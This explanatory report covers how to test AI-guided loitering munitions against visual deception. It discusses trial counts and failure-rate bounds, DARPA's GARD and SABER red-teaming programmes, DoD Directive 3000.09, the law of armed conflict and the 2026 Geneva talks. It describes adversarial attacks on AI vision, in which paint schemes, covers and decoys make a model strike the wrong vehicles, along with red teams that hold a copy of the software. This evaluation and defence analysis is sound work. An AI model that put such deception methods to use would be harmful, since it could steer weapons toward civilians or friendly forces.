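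Terrain and weather multiply the number of test flights needed. Four kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three vehicle types, five disguises and three approach angles make 720 combinations, and flying each one 60 times would take 43,200 flights. Testers therefore have to choose conditions at random, roughly in proportion to how often soldiers will meet them, and add flights where a mistake would be most dangerous.

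The test range should hold friendly and civilian vehicles in realistic numbers, because testers cannot measure how often the munition strikes a bus if the only vehicles there are tanks. Some flights should have no enemy vehicles on the range. Any strike on those flights is a mistake, and an enemy that hides its trucks well creates the same conditions in combat.

To measure how much a disguise helps, testers need to test the munition against the same vehicles with the disguise, without it, and under a plain cover of similar colour, in random order. They should also record what the munition hit when it missed the vehicle and what it did after losing its lock, because a count of missed trucks alone would not distinguish a munition that came down in an empty field from one that hit an ambulance.

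Finally, a separate team should play the enemy and be free to change paint, covers and dummies between flights. Some members should have no access to the software, and others should have a complete copy, as an enemy would after recovering an intact munition.

### How many trials are enough

Even a perfect result leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If a munition fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

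p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

The last column of the table applies that rate to 10,000 launches, about the number of Hornets that Ukraine reportedly used in three months.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10,000 launches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. A single failure in 60 trials raises the limit to 7.7%, and a test with one failure needs about 4,700 trials to support a limit of 0.1%. Splitting the trials also weakens the result. If 60 flights without a failure are divided equally among four kinds of weather, only 15 take place in fog, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 18% in those conditions.

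Some failures are so rare that a test of this size would probably miss them. Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down about one allied aircraft per 20,500 sorties. If each sortie counts as one trial, a test of 3,000 trials would have had an 86% chance of finding no failures.

The formula also assumes independent trials, but repeated passes over the same truck in the same light are far from independent. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passes at each site and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. If testers make 100 passes at each of 30 sites and ρ is 0.2, their 3,000 passes give about as much information as 144 independent ones. A test with no failures then supports a limit of about 2%, not the 0.1% it would support if all the passes were independent.

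### Why a result expires

A measured failure rate applies only to the model and the appearances tested. An opponent looks for appearances that fool the model rather than picking them at random.

A hypothetical test uses 20 paint schemes, one of which makes the munition fail 20% of the time while the others never do, so the average failure rate is 1%. With three flights for each scheme, the test has a 51% chance of producing no failures. If an opponent then discovers the scheme that causes failures and paints every truck with it, the failure rate rises to 20%, even though the munition hasn't changed.

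Retraining a model with striped trucks added to its training images may change every weight, so the new version can make mistakes that the old one did not. Developers can easily run the new version on recordings of earlier test flights to check whether it still handles the old disguises. But a recording follows the path the aircraft took at the time, so it cannot show where the munition would have flown if the new model had chosen another object. The recordings also don't contain tricks that nobody has tried yet.

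If developers updated the model every two weeks and repeated a 3,000-flight test each time, they would need 214 flights a day. An army that adapts as quickly as Ukraine says it does will therefore use models with much weaker statistical support. It can partly compensate by narrowing the search area or requiring approval for each strike until the new version has its own record.

### DARPA's test programmes

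The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded two programmes on deceiving AI. It announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. The GARD teams publicly released their main tools, including Armory, software for testing attacks and defences against each other under repeatable conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in everyday places such as streets and shops. Researchers can use these tools to compare defences fairly, but the photographs are weak evidence of how well a defence would work on a munition approaching a truck from the air.

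The second, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is closer to the test described above. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have demonstrated attacks on AI mostly in laboratory conditions, where they control the data. SABER is meant to attack working military systems in the field.

The test systems in DARPA's SABER programme are off-road vehicles with colour cameras and laser scanners, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the attacking team will have to consider effects on several sensors at once. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, so that DARPA can measure how much inside knowledge helps. It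 may use physical objects as well as hacking. The drone carries the sensors that a well-equipped munition might have, but it does not have to pick a target and dive on it.

AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes a four-month SABER planning stage followed by nine months with four exercises to establish baseline measurements for attackers and defenders. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes field tests. No results from SABER appear to be public.

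### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not ban autonomous target selection, but it requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and be tested realistically before they enter service.

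The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area that the commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A munition without a data link cannot get that input, so it must break off. The directive also requires the armed services to make weapons that use AI resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. If ordinary paint could reliably turn a munition towards the wrong vehicles, that munition would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

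The directive also allows for test results going out of date. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must review a weapon again if its algorithms, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Smaller changes after the initial operational tests still require testing. It is a matter of judgement whether a new paint scheme or routine retraining is a big enough change to require another senior review.

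Three features weaken these protections:

- The directive gives no number for "sufficient confidence". It tells the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but no threshold for a vision-guided munition appears to be public.
- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The definitions, which AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* reproduces in an unofficial copy, put munitions that home in on a target chosen by an operator in this group. A lock-on munition must still pass ordinary testing, but a weapon that also has an autonomous mode needs the senior review.
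- Officials can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, as Breaking Defense notes.

The policy is also changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the 2023 text is the newest known public version.

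Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the requirement for human judgement "apparently" disappeared from a Pentagon AI memo in January. But the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

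In a letter to the Pentagon in June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting US service members. He also warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents, because an ally might respond by withdrawing access to its bases or airspace. He cited no case of this in the surviving public record, but if he is right, an opponent could gain more by making an American weapon hit an ally's vehicles than by protecting one of its own trucks.

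The Pentagon also plans to rely more on combat experience. Two officials wrote in October 2026 that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which autonomous systems it buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. In combat, unlike on a test range, the opponent is really trying to survive. But errors are hard to count in combat, especially those of munitions without a data link.

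### Who publishes test results

No country appears to publish how often a named loitering munition fails under visual deception. Ukraine's announced test of guidance modules comes closest, but Ukraine reported passes without error rates, and the test did not cover disguises.

The United States publishes its policy but little about how the policy is applied. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's review, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming".

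Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy could use a table of failure rates by paint scheme to decide how to paint its vehicles. An army could still publish the number of trials, the range of conditions and the upper limit on strikes against civilian vehicles without naming the disguises that worked. Outsiders would then at least know whether a test involved 60 flights or 3,000.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

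Existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) lists the main duties: soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties in detail. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, and the United States accepts many of its rules without being a party.

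The law sets no maximum error rate, and a weapon is not unlawful merely because an enemy can fool it. The protocol does prohibit attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. If a munition confuses army trucks with civilian ones, the legality of an attack therefore depends heavily on where commanders use it. They might lawfully send it over a desert that holds only tanks, but using it over a road that civilians also use could be indiscriminate.

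Precautions depend on what the commander knows. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. In the earlier example, painting the enemy's trucks raised the chance that a strike hit a civilian vehicle from 25% to 50%. A commander who has seen photographs of painted trucks can no longer assume that the chance is 25%. If nobody can recall the munition, planners must take these precautions before launch, when they choose the area, time and target classes.

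Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Because enemies will try to deceive the weapon, a serious review would have to consider how it behaves when they do. But the article does not prescribe any tests or specify when a retrained model becomes a new weapon. The US directive also requires legal reviews, and it is more specific than the treaty about changed algorithms and countermeasures.

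The rules also bind the side doing the deceiving. It may use camouflage and decoys, but it may not paint a red cross on an army truck or pose as civilians to kill or capture an enemy. Whether it may paint a supply truck in civilian colours just to get it past a drone is less clear.

These rules offer the launching side's own soldiers little protection. The law of armed conflict deals mainly with civilians, prisoners, the wounded and the enemy, and largely leaves friendly fire to each army's regulations. The US directive covers friendly fire as a form of unintended engagement.

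### The Geneva talks

States have discussed special rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the states agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028.

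A binding treaty is still possible after this result. A group of government experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block it.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The Red Cross says 163 states backed a call at the UN General Assembly in October to negotiate an instrument. The figures measure different things, since a state can vote for negotiations and still want a voluntary result.

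Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relaying *The Guardian*, says that Russia led the opposition and obstructed the talks from the first day, while American delegates hesitated over a binding treaty but sought a compromise. It lists Ukraine, China, Iran, and European and NATO states among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one. But it also lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, so the position of these four is unclear.

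Opponents of a new treaty argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. Supporters reply that autonomous weapons raise new problems. The Red Cross emphasises that these weapons, unlike bullets, can be unpredictable. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

Visual deception makes "unpredictable" harder to define. A munition may select the right targets in every test, then start selecting civilian trucks because the enemy has repainted its own trucks. It would pass if negotiators judged predictability only by how a weapon performs on a test range. They could instead require tests against an opponent who adapts, as the Pentagon's directive already does, but states would then have to agree on how much evidence is enough and who may inspect it. Lock-on munitions would probably fall outside the new rules either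 way, because the talks concern weapons that select their own targets. Existing law would still apply if a tracker slipped from an army truck to the bus beside it.
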